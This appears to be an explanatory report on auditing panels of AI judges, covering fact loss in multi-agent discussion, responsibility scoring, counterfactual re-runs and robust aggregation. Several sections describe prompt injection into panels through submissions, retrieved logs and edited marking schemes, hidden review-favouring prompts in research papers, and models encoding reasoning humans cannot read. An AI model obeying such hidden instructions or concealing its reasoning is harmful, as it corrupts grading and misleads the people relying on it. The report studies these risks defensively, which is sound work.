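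Models might also pass each other hidden meanings that a reader would miss. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text that human readers can't interpret. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of this in Astra's traces. Neither finding is about messages between panellists, so an auditor has no particular reason to suspect hidden meanings in a transcript, but can't rule them out by reading it.

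### What survives a discussion

Many panels end with a statement of what they agreed. The statement may omit most of what the panellists raised, even if every sentence in it is true. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured such omissions in *The Deliberative Illusion* using DelibTrace, a method that follows individual facts through a discussion.

GPT-5 splits the background to a yes-or-no question into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one checkable piece of information. It merges duplicates and marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or answers the question. Each agent then receives some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. The agents exchange messages for three rounds. After each round, a judge model lists the facts and the position in every agent's latest output.

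Wan and colleagues compare the facts at the start with the facts that remain by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either, |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|. For the group as a whole, the result is close to the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions. They ran the method on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news articles. These are the scores for critical facts when every agent could read every other agent's messages:

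| Model | Questions | Before discussion | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Dilemmas | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | News | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3 | Dilemmas | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3 | News | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | Dilemmas | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 3.5 | News | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The largest loss, about 72%, occurred when GPT-4.1 agents discussed the news and each could read only some of the others' messages. Much of the loss came from the discussion itself. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds on the news questions without reading one another's messages, they dropped 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in full discussion. The remaining facts also tended to be more general than the lost ones.

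Which facts are critical is partly a matter of opinion. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's labels about 77% of the time and agreed only moderately with one another. Individual agents' scores fell even further than the group's, but they are harder to interpret because, under this formula, an agent's score also falls when it picks up facts from the others.

The agents' positions converged as facts disappeared from their messages. Wan and colleagues measured the convergence with entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of agents holding each position. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0.67 when five agents split three to two and zero when they all agree. For GPT-4.1, it fell steadily from round to round. Telling agents to be stubborn kept more of them in disagreement but barely changed how many facts remained in their messages, so a dissenting vote doesn't guarantee that the panel's final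 messages cover the evidence.

A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.60 on the news questions after three rounds, while a group of three GPT versions scored 0.36. Most of this advantage may come from including two models that drop fewer facts, rather than from mixing models. The three models scored 0.32, 0.65 and 0.72 in groups of their own, an average of 0.56.

It is less clear how much the lost facts affected the decisions. In one test, Wan and colleagues used only cases that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts, and the group got 19.2% of them wrong. This selection left no single-model errors for the discussion to correct.

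Unlike in the experiment, the members of most grading panels all read the same submission and can return to it, so a fact that drops out of their messages may still affect their votes. But someone who relies on the panel's final statement can't tell what the panellists considered. If one panellist pointed out in round one that a paper's control group was too small and nobody mentioned it again, the final statement might praise the method without qualification, and an auditor would find the objection only in the earlier messages. An operator who summarises a panel's decision for others should therefore base the summary on all the rounds and list the objections that nobody answered.

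### "C's point persuaded me"

The reviewer can confirm from the record that B received C's message and that it made the point B describes. The reviewer can also check whether B had already made the same point before its first vote, and whether the point is true of the submission. If C wrote that the submission includes a control experiment and it doesn't, B's stated reason is a bad one, whatever actually caused its vote.

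If all of this checks out, the reviewer may infer that B had access to C's point and gave it as a justification. C's message is then the natural place to look first for the cause of B's vote. But B's mention of the point is not strong evidence that B would have voted fail without it, since Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity labels that made almost no difference to its choices.

Other explanations would fit the same sentence. C's confidence may have influenced B more than C's argument did. B may also have moved towards the verdict its model tends to give anyway. Wan and colleagues found that the majority position after discussion matched the model's own direct answer in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the questions and how the agents were arranged. For a yes-or-no question, this is only moderately above chance, but it is enough to make B's usual verdict worth knowing.

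The hidden line could also be the cause, and B's failure to mention it is only weak evidence against that. To find out whether C's message was the cause, the reviewer would have to run B again without that message.

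## How can one panellist's effect on the verdict be measured?

In the invented case of the five panellists, C could have affected the verdict by voting pass and by sending B a message. A reviewer can calculate the effect of the vote from the aggregation rule, but has to run B again to measure the effect of the message.

### Decisive votes

The simplest way to test whether a vote caused a verdict is to ask whether changing that vote would have changed the verdict. The submission needed three pass votes and got exactly three, so it would have failed if B, C or E had voted fail. But changing one vote in a 5–0 result doesn't change the verdict, so the test oddly implies that no panellist caused the pass.

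Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how far each vote is from being decisive. A vote's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change before the outcome depended on it. A vote that did not help to cause the outcome scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, each supporter scores 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before that supporter's vote became decisive. If the candidate wins 6–5, each supporter scores 1.

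For five panellists, the scores depend on both the votes and the rule.

| Rule | Votes | Outcome | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes to pass | B, C and E pass, A and D fail | Passes 3–2 | 1 each for B, C and E |
| Three votes to pass | Four pass, one fails | Passes 4–1 | 1/2 for each passing vote |
| Three votes to pass | All pass | Passes 5–0 | 1/3 for each vote |
| All five must pass | B, C and E pass, A and D fail | Fails | 1/2 each for A and D |

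The weights in a weighted vote can be a misleading guide to each judge's influence. In Arize's sample jury, any two of the three judges outweigh the third in a vote between two labels, so the judge with the lower weight is decisive as often as the others. Larger differences in weight do matter. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which voters hold several votes each, and one voter scores 1 while another scores 1/2.

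The scores of B, C and E add up to 3, so they can't be read as shares of the verdict. They aren't criticism either, because Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions, and a panellist can cast a decisive vote and be right. According to *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016), the measure matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility, which may make it easier to explain to someone contesting a grade.

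Counting votes doesn't measure a panellist's effect if an adjudicator makes the final decision, as in the panel of Hamdi and colleagues. A reviewer would have to change the panellist's vote and run the adjudicator again.

Counting also treats the votes as independent. Suppose A had voted pass too, for a 4–1 result, and B votes pass only when C does. Counting gives B and C a score of 1/2 each. But if C had voted fail, B would have too, and the submission would have failed with only two pass votes. C's true score is therefore 1, while B's is still 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's definition can handle this because it uses a model of which votes depend on others, but someone first has to find out whether B's vote depends on C's.

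### Running B again without C's message

In a counterfactual re-run, the reviewer runs all or part of the panel again with one element removed or changed. To test how C's message affected B's second vote, the reviewer runs B many times on the exact input it received before that vote, then the same number of times on that input with only C's message deleted.

Each version needs to be run more than once. If B passes this submission half the time regardless of the message it receives, two runs will disagree half the time, and a reviewer could easily mistake the disagreement for an effect of the message.

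Suppose B passes the submission in 18 of 20 runs with C's message and in 6 of 20 without it. The pass rates are p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.3, a difference of 60 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is

(p₁ − p₀) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/20 + p₀(1 − p₀)/20]

which gives 0.60 ± 0.24, or roughly 36 to 84 points. The message almost certainly makes B more likely to vote pass, but the size of the effect is uncertain. With 80 runs of each version and the same pass rates, the interval would shrink to about 48 to 72 points. An effect of only a few points would take many hundreds of runs to detect.

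These figures describe B's general behaviour, but the reviewer wants to know about one recorded vote. Taken at face value, they still limit the answer. B passes the submission in 18 of 20 runs with the message and 6 of 20 without it, so at most 6 of the 18 passes would have happened anyway. At least 12 of the 18, or two-thirds, therefore depended on the message. At most 14 of the 18, or 78%, did, because B fails the submission in only 14 of 20 runs without the message. So the message probably made the difference to the recorded vote, but more runs can't make this certain.

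The other four panellists split two to two in the final vote, so B's vote decided the outcome. If the other votes had stayed the same, removing C's message from B's input would have cut the submission's chance of passing from 90% to 30%. But A, D and E also read the message, so to measure its effect on the verdict, the reviewer has to remove it from everyone's input and repeat the whole second vote.

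Deleting C's message removes both C's argument and C's verdict, so the reviewer can't tell which one changed B's vote. If the reviewer deletes only the argument and B still passes the submission in 17 or 18 of 20 runs, the argument had little effect on B's vote. B's statement that "C's point persuaded me" would then be misleading, even though C's message did change the vote.

The test is harder when panellists write in turn. If E's message answers C's, B can still learn C's point from E's reply, so deleting C's message alone may not change B's vote. The reviewer can also regenerate every message after C's, which measures the full effect of C's contribution but takes more calls. Similarly, if C and E make the same point independently, B's vote may change only when both messages are removed.

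### Models that nobody can replay exactly

A hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Computers round their intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. On a shared server, that order can depend on which other requests are being processed at the time. A tiny difference sometimes changes which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges.

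In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) meet the conditions for exact replay by running models with published weights on their own server, with fixed seeds, one request at a time and no other work on the server. Processing several requests together breaks exactness, even in software modes meant to preserve it. Customers of a closed model can't control any of these conditions, so they can only compare frequencies, as in the example with 20 runs.

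Exact replay would let the reviewer reproduce B's recorded vote, which confirms that the model and settings are the right ones. If the panel runs at a higher temperature, the reviewer would still need to repeat the run with the message deleted. After the deletion, the same seed no longer corresponds to the same choice of words, so a single run shows only one of many possible outcomes.

If the developer has retired B's version, the reviewer can no longer run the test. The reviewer can test a newer version instead, but a 60-point difference would then describe only the newer version. If the newer version had a similar pass rate with C's message in place, that would be mildly reassuring, though the two versions could reach the same rate for different reasons.

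The operator can avoid this problem by testing close decisions while the model is still available. It could test each verdict that depends on one vote and in which a panellist changed its vote after the discussion. If 2% of 50,000 submissions a year met both conditions, 40 extra runs for each would add 40,000 calls. That is about 5% of the 750,000 calls a year that a panel of five already makes with one round of messages.

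### How often do messages change verdicts?

Research on groups of models gives a reviewer some idea of what to expect before testing a particular message. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, took 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing those on which commenters had disagreed most, and gave them to pairs of models. Both models gave a verdict at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds.

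| Pair | Agreed at once | Changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.0% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.6% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

The last column gives shares of all the disputes, including those that ended immediately because the models agreed. In the roughly 464 disputes where GPT-4.1 and Gemini initially disagreed, Gemini changed its verdict about 89% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so only six times.

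GPT-4.1 behaved very differently when the models answered in turn. Almost 90% of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, but only 40% did in the opposite order. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used a statistical model to separate an AI model's tendency to repeat its own verdict from its tendency to follow another's. The statistical model estimates how much the odds of a verdict multiply if the AI model gave it in the previous round, and how much they multiply if another has already given it in the current round.

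| Model | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 5.21 |

Hearing one other model's verdict earlier in the same round influenced GPT-4.1 slightly more than its own previous verdict did. An operator testing whether a panellist is easily influenced should therefore use the panel's actual speaking order.

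The change rates include changes from any cause, and each debate ran only once, so some models may have changed their verdicts by chance. The three models are also out of date. The dependence on speaking order is probably the most useful result, because it shows that a model's tendency to keep its verdict is not fixed.

Being outnumbered also puts pressure on panellists. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel and used system prompts to give them opposing beliefs about a scientific or technological topic. Panellists in the minority changed their answer during deliberation 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

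B first voted with the 3–2 majority to fail the submission and then switched sides, which is less common than switching to join a majority. That is a reason to test B's vote before the others, though it doesn't prove anything about the hidden line.

On the three-judge panels, minority judges with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed on panels that mixed different models, most clearly with seven judges.

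Carro and colleagues also built pairs of panels that had the same speaking order and differed only in the belief given to one judge. An auditor could use this design to measure the effect of a whole panellist. For example, they could replace C with a copy instructed to take the opposite view, then compare how often each panel passes the submission.

### Later messages may matter less

Testing each message by re-running the panel without it takes a lot of computation when the discussion is long, so it helps to know which messages tend to matter. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) effectively removed all the later messages at once. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In one version, the proposer and critic argued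 for two rounds before the judge decided. In the other, the judge saw only the solution and the critic's opening position.

The critic helped the judge in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later arguments in 94% to 99% of cases. The critic's opening position accounted for all of the improvement over hearing the proposer alone.

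In the two combinations where adding a critic didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less of their own checking when a critic was present. As judge, gpt-oss-20B did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It tended to summarise the critic's objection and treat it as evidence.

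A reviewer with a limited budget could reasonably start with the first message that disagreed with B. But these tasks have answers that a judge can check, and there was only one judge. On a panel that grades essays, a later message might matter more because it creates a majority.

### The same answer, with and without the discussion

Some judges, such as adjudicators, read a discussion without taking part in it. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested how reading the discussion affects their ratings. Small open models answered a question, then answered it again after reading statements from six named people. Judge models rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without seeing the statements and once with them. Since the answer was identical, any systematic difference between the two ratings came from the judge seeing the statements.

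The judges reacted in opposite directions. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people had been right and lower ratings when all six had been wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two small open models did the reverse, and Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no pattern on the same questions. Averaging the judges' ratings could cancel out these effects and make the discussion seem to have no influence.

The statements affected the answers as well. On questions about common misconceptions, a classifier estimated the probability that an answer endorsed a particular false claim. The average was 14.2% when the model simply answered again and 32.6% after six people had made that claim. Six correct statements lowered it only to 9.0%. An auditor testing C's message also needs a control like the version without statements, which shows how much answers change on a second attempt alone.

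Even without the discussion, the four open-model judges agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A change in one judge's score is therefore hard to interpret unless the auditor knows how that judge uses the scale. Guerra and colleagues wrote the six statements themselves, so a real panel's discussion could have a larger or smaller effect. Their method still suits an adjudicator well, since an operator can have the adjudicator rate each submission before and after reading the panellists' reasons.

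### Audita

Du and Chen combine several of these methods in Audita, an audit system designed for groups of AI agents that command machines in factories and warehouses. It has four main steps:

- **Signed messages:** Each message carries its author's signature, lists the earlier messages it acts on, and states what effect it is meant to have. A seal of the kind used on tamper-evident logs protects the record.
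- **Production gate:** Audita discards any message whose effect never reached the outcome. If the harness had cut C's message from B's input, the gate should rule it out as a cause of B's vote, however persuasive it was.
- **Grading:** Audita gives each remaining cause a score of 1/(|X| + |W|). X is the smallest set of messages that would have to change to avoid the outcome, and W contains any other messages that must stay as they were. In a 4–1 pass, two passing votes would have to change, so each scores 1/2, as in Chockler and Halpern's method.
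- **Replay:** Audita removes each proposed cause and runs the system again. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin.

Audita also records which duties each agent had and whether it broke them. If C had a duty to judge only by the marking scheme but repeated the hidden line as a grading instruction, Audita could report that C's breach helped cause the pass. B might be equally decisive without having broken any rule.

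Audita's guarantees assume that the system can be replayed exactly, that all influence between agents passes through the recorded channel, and that nobody steals a signing key. A panel of closed models can't be replayed exactly, but Audita can instead use repeated runs and report a confidence interval. If the harness holds the panellists' keys, the signatures don't protect against a dishonest operator.

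### How well does Audita work?

Du and Chen tested Audita on a group of models solving school maths problems. A planner, three solvers, an aggregator and a verifier worked on each problem. The researchers planted faults and, for each failure, compared the responsibility scores from several methods with the true scores and added up the differences.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Asking a model to name the culprit | 0.589 |
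| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over different combinations of agents | 0.223 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Audita with duties and the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita with duties but no answers | 0.159 |

These results somewhat favour Audita because the true scores are based on Chockler and Halpern's definition and the agents' duties, both of which Audita applies. Without the duties, Audita does no better than changing one step at a time. Its lead over Shapley values is also modest, and on the smallest model tested, Shapley values had a lower error (0.041 against 0.111).

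The comparison shows a weakness in asking for a single culprit. In 95% to 98% of the failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so naming one left out the other. In a separate simulation of 300 accidents with no culprit, Audita identified none, while judge models named one every time, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none".

When Du and Chen forged entries in the record, Audita's verdict didn't change if it could check the signatures. On an unsigned copy, the forgeries made an innocent agent look responsible in all 450 tests. Influence outside the record was a bigger problem. When the agents did 31% of their coordination through other channels, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, although it didn't assign any of it to the wrong agent.

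All of these tests used simulated incidents. The time needed for the exact calculation doubles with each additional candidate message and reaches about a second at around eight. At that rate, fifteen candidates, one for each vote and message from five panellists, would take about two minutes. That is acceptable for an appeal, but 30 candidates would take more than a month.

For panels, the most doubtful part of Audita is its reliance on citations. It finds possible causes by following the messages that each agent cites as the basis for its actions. But B might cite C's argument and omit the message that actually influenced B. Replay can expose a false citation, because removing the cited message would make no difference. A missing citation is harder to catch, since Audita may never consider the omitted message as a cause. The harness could solve this by listing every message in B's input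 as a citation, but there would then be more candidates to test.

### Asking a model who was responsible

It is much cheaper to give a model the transcript and ask which agent caused the outcome. The main test of this approach is Who&When, a benchmark from 2025. According to *FALAT* (2026), it contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and human annotators labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the target as

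i* = min{i : correcting step i would make the run succeed}

so the right answer is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run.

Du and Chen cite the best original results as 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier because an agent may speak many times and picking any of its steps counts as correct, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out.

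Scores have improved since then, mostly through better methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods with the recent models GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max.

| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best original results, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Reading the whole transcript at once | 62.0–62.5% | 14.7–17.9% |
| Repeatedly choosing the half that contains the error | 54.9–64.1% | 31.5–37.5% |
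| DeFA | 68.5–72.3% | 48.9–52.7% |

DeFA first maps which steps used information from earlier ones. It then looks for suspicious steps, traces each error's source and effects, and chooses the step that best explains the failure. Liao and colleagues use a similar method and report gains of 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over earlier step scores on the benchmark's two parts. In their "counterfactual" check, a model only judges whether a correction would have worked, without rerunning anything.

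The annotators' labels also rest on judgement rather than re-runs, so some of the apparent mistakes may be correct answers. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. Its creators inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). On 300 text examples from the benchmark, Deng and colleagues found the right step in 76.3% to 80.3% of cases, compared with 68.3% to 71.7% for reading the whole transcript. Inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, however.

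Audita has no advantage when nobody can rerun the system. On the original Who&When transcripts, a reduced version that only read the text named the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for simpler methods using the same model.

Each case in Who&When has one agent as the correct answer, whereas the 3–2 pass had three decisive voters. A model's answer is more useful to a reviewer as a suggestion of what to test first, especially after a discussion with dozens of messages. In the invented case, B received only four messages from the others, so the reviewer could test each message with 20 runs and run the original input 20 times, for 100 calls in total.

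## How does outside text reach a panel, and do several models resist it better than one?

The hidden line in the invented case may have reached B twice, first in the submission and again in C's message. Outside text can enter a panel at four points, which differ in who can write there and how many panellists read it.

| Entry point | Who can put text there | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| The submission | Its author | Usually every panellist |
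| Retrieved documents | Anyone who can edit a web page, database or log that a panellist consults | The panellists that retrieve the document |
| A panellist's message | Whoever wrote the text that the panellist repeats | Every panellist that receives the message |
| The panel's configuration, such as its system prompt and marking scheme | The operator's staff, a supplier, or an intruder with access | Every panellist, for every submission |

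The second route can be indirect. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes panels that approve changes to cloud computing systems. An attacker could plant an instruction in a log or error message. If an AI agent reads it while preparing a change, the instruction may end up in the evidence the panel reads.

Few outsiders can alter a panel's configuration, but doing so can cause more damage than tampering with a submission. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) surveys 45 works. In one of them, by Maloyan and Namiot, attacks through the system prompt succeeded 15 percentage points more often on average than attacks through the submitted text. In another, Ding and colleagues made small edits to a judge's marking scheme that cut its accuracy on questions of harmlessness by up to 27.9%, while its results on the usual benchmark stayed good. Independent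 evaluators rated the altered schemes above the originals for quality. An operator therefore shouldn't approve a marking scheme just because it reads well, and should retest the panel on work from its own field after every edit.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

The best-known attempts to influence AI graders came from researchers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints contained instructions, hidden from human readers, asking AI models for a favourable review. According to iAfrica, the papers came from 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University, KAIST, Columbia University and the University of Washington, and most were in computer science. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) counts 18 such manuscripts. Neither count shows how many reviewers gave these papers to a model, or whether the hidden text changed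 any decision.

A Waseda professor defended the practice as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI although conferences forbid it. Lin mentions an author who planned to withdraw the paper, and describes a similar defence, that the text tested whether reviewers followed the rules. This defence is weak, because a test needs an instruction that leaves a recognisable mark in the review, and a request for praise doesn't leave a clear one. People write favourable reviews too. The author also gains if the reviewer breaks the rule.

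The organisers of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected the defence in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. They called it scientific misconduct to submit a paper with a hidden prompt meant to obtain a favourable review. ICML did not allow its reviewers to use language models, but the organisers did not accept this as an excuse. They compared the hidden prompt to a bribe offered to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take bribes. They did accept hidden prompts meant to detect AI use.

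*LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) quotes an author whose paper was rejected by a major conference before review because it contained a hidden prompt. The author had added the prompt without consulting the co-authors, and the conference's policies did not explicitly forbid such prompts.

ICML's 2026 rules are more explicit. Its *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to reject every submission by the same author, even if some co-authors didn't know about the attempt. ICML also collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may give them to other conferences and journals on request. These rules give co-authors a strong reason to check the final file, though they can punish people who had no part in the deception.

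ICML rejected 497 papers in 2026 because reviewers serving on behalf of those submissions had used language models after agreeing not to. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain that the organisers hid an instruction in the submitted papers that told any model writing a review to include two phrases, drawn at random for each paper from a list of 170,000. This exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had broken the agreement, and a person checked every case. Of these reviewers, 398 were serving on behalf of their own submissions.

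The NeurIPS conference also used hidden prompts in the same year. Its organisers told The Transmitter that discussing the prompts in detail would make them less effective (*Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026). Sören Auer, a computer scientist who reviewed for NeurIPS, objected that such a trap presumes bad faith and damages the trust that reviewing depends on.

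The authors' defence, that they were catching reviewers who secretly use a model, would not apply to an official panel of AI judges, because the rules already require models to read every paper.

### Why a majority can beat a single judge

Suppose five judges each give the right verdict on 70% of items. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

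or about 84%, compared with 70% for one judge.

If the judges tend to fail on the same items, most of this gain disappears. The beta-binomial model represents the problem by giving each item its own difficulty. Every judge has the same chance, q, of being right about a particular item, and q varies from item to item around the judges' average accuracy, p:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), where s = 1/ρ − 1

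When the error correlation ρ is close to 0, q is close to p for every item, and the judges' errors are effectively independent. When ρ is close to 1, q is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the judges are right or wrong together. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.7, a majority vote of five judges is right only about 71% of the time.

Correlated errors also make a unanimous verdict less reliable. With independent errors, a 5–0 verdict from these judges would be right about 99% of the time. At ρ = 0.7, it would be right about 76% of the time, because all five judges would be wrong on about 18% of items.

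Yang and colleagues estimated ρ for juries made up of one model sampled several times. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.944 and 0.972 for Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for MiniMax models. Adding jurors made almost no difference to accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B, it was 46.3% with one juror, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

The Qwen3-1.7B figures show that the jurors' votes were nearly identical, but they don't show that this correlation made the jury less accurate. A single juror was right less than half the time, so if the jurors' errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right even less often, about 43% of the time.

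Across all the single-model juries, predictions that assumed independence missed the observed accuracy by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another preference test. The beta-binomial predictions missed by only 0.8 and 0.4 points, but Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the juries' own votes, which probably makes the fit look better than it is.

Mixing models helps less than operators may hope. In the same experiment, mixed juries also did worse than they would have if their members' errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that choosing judges from different model families did not consistently produce different errors. Retraining the same base model with another random seed also did little to make errors differ. Two judges trained this way had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different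 models in the same collection.

On the preference test RewardBench, removing one group of judges with correlated errors corrected 150 of the 319 verdicts that the majority had got wrong. That count doesn't subtract any correct verdicts that the removal may have overturned. An operator with some human-graded examples can make the same comparison, which is a better guide to a panel's diversity than the names of its models' developers.

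### When most panellists follow the same instruction

Error correlation between models on ordinary items is only a rough guide to how a panel handles an injected instruction. Two models may disagree about which essays are good and still both follow the same hidden instruction.

ICML's test suggests this could happen often. Shortly before the submission deadline, Agarwal and colleagues tried their hidden instruction on frontier models, and most followed it more than 80% of the time. If each of five panellists independently followed an instruction 80% of the time, at least three would follow it in about 94% of cases. A majority vote would then make the panel easier to influence than any one of its members. If each followed it only 30% of the time, a majority would follow it in about 16% of cases.

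A panel resists an instruction better than one judge only if most of its members would usually ignore it. The 80% figure may be too high for grading, since ICML asked only for two harmless phrases, and a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to change its verdict. An operator can measure how often its own judges follow such instructions before deciding how many to use.

According to a survey by Al Masoud and colleagues, Maloyan and Namiot found in 2025 that attacks succeeded 27% to 44% of the time against GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus individually, and 50% to 68% of the time against individual open models. Committees of seven diverse models cut the success rate to between 10% and 19%. However, the judges that the survey names for that study date from 2023 to early 2025.

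If an attack succeeded against each of seven independent judges 30% of the time, it would sway the majority vote about 13% of the time, which is in the reported range. If it succeeded against each judge 50% of the time, voting would not lower the rate. The committees may have consisted mostly of the stronger models, or attack text tuned to one model may have worked less well on the rest. The survey names only five judges for the study, so it doesn't show which seven formed a committee.

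*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect. Committees of five to seven models with different architectures reduced the success rate of one automated attack to between 19.3% and 26.8%. In preliminary experiments, committees from a single model family gave much less protection. Maloyan and Namiot also used this attack, so the two sets of results may not be independent.

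A shared prompt can also give different models the same weakness. Li and colleagues, in another study from the survey, found that changing only the prompt template could change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points. If every panellist receives the same poor template, adding another developer's model may not help much. The form of the judgement matters too. Raina and colleagues found that judges scoring one text at a time were easier to manipulate than judges comparing two.

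### Using the median

An operator can limit the effect of a few manipulated scores by changing the aggregation rule, for example from the mean to the median. Suppose five panellists give a submission 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7 out of 10. The mean and the median are both 6. If the panellist that gave 7 follows a hidden instruction and gives 10, the mean rises to 6.6, but the median stays at 6.

| Panellists that follow the instruction | Scores | Mean | Median |
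|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6.0 | 6 |
| One | 5, 6, 6, 6, 10 | 6.6 | 6 |
| Two | 5, 6, 6, 10, 10 | 7.4 | 6 |
| Three | 5, 6, 10, 10, 10 | 8.2 | 10 |

In the last row the median is worse than the mean, because it now ignores the two panellists that did their job.

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *RoPoLL*, apply the same idea to panels that score several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and correctness. Taking a separate median for each quality can miss an odd combination. If a text deserves 2.5 out of 5 on two qualities and a faulty judge gives it 0 and 5, neither score is outside the scale, but the pair is far from the pairs that the other judges give. RoPoLL uses the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' sets of scores:

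ŷ = arg min_z Σ ‖z − y_i‖

Here y_i is the set of scores from judge i. The calculation starts from the mean and repeatedly reduces the weight of judges far from the current estimate. It takes microseconds and doesn't require guessing in advance how many judges are faulty.

Acharya and colleagues compared the geometric median with the mean on panels of three judges, replacing some of the judges' scores with false ones. On one test set, scored from 0 to 4, they corrupted 30% of the scores by setting each quality at random to 0 or 4. The error was 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. When the false scores were all zeros, the two methods' errors were much closer. With no corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

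When the false scores could lie far outside the scale, the mean's error reached about 4,951 and RoPoLL's about 9.2. This is the most dramatic result but a less useful one, because a harness should reject such scores before combining them, and a combined score with an error of 9.2 is useless on a scale from 0 to 4.

Acharya and colleagues prove that no aggregation rule can recover the right answer from the scores alone if more than half of them are corrupt, as when two judges in a panel of three give corrupt scores.

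Their experiments also spread the corruption across judges and items at random, whereas a hidden instruction concentrates it on particular items. Suppose 5% of each judge's scores are corrupt. If the corruption is independent, two or more judges in a panel of three will be corrupt on only about 0.7% of items. If it comes from hidden instructions that every judge follows, all three will be corrupt on the same 5% of items, so the median will be wrong on each of them. An operator who knows only the average corruption rate can't tell these two cases apart.

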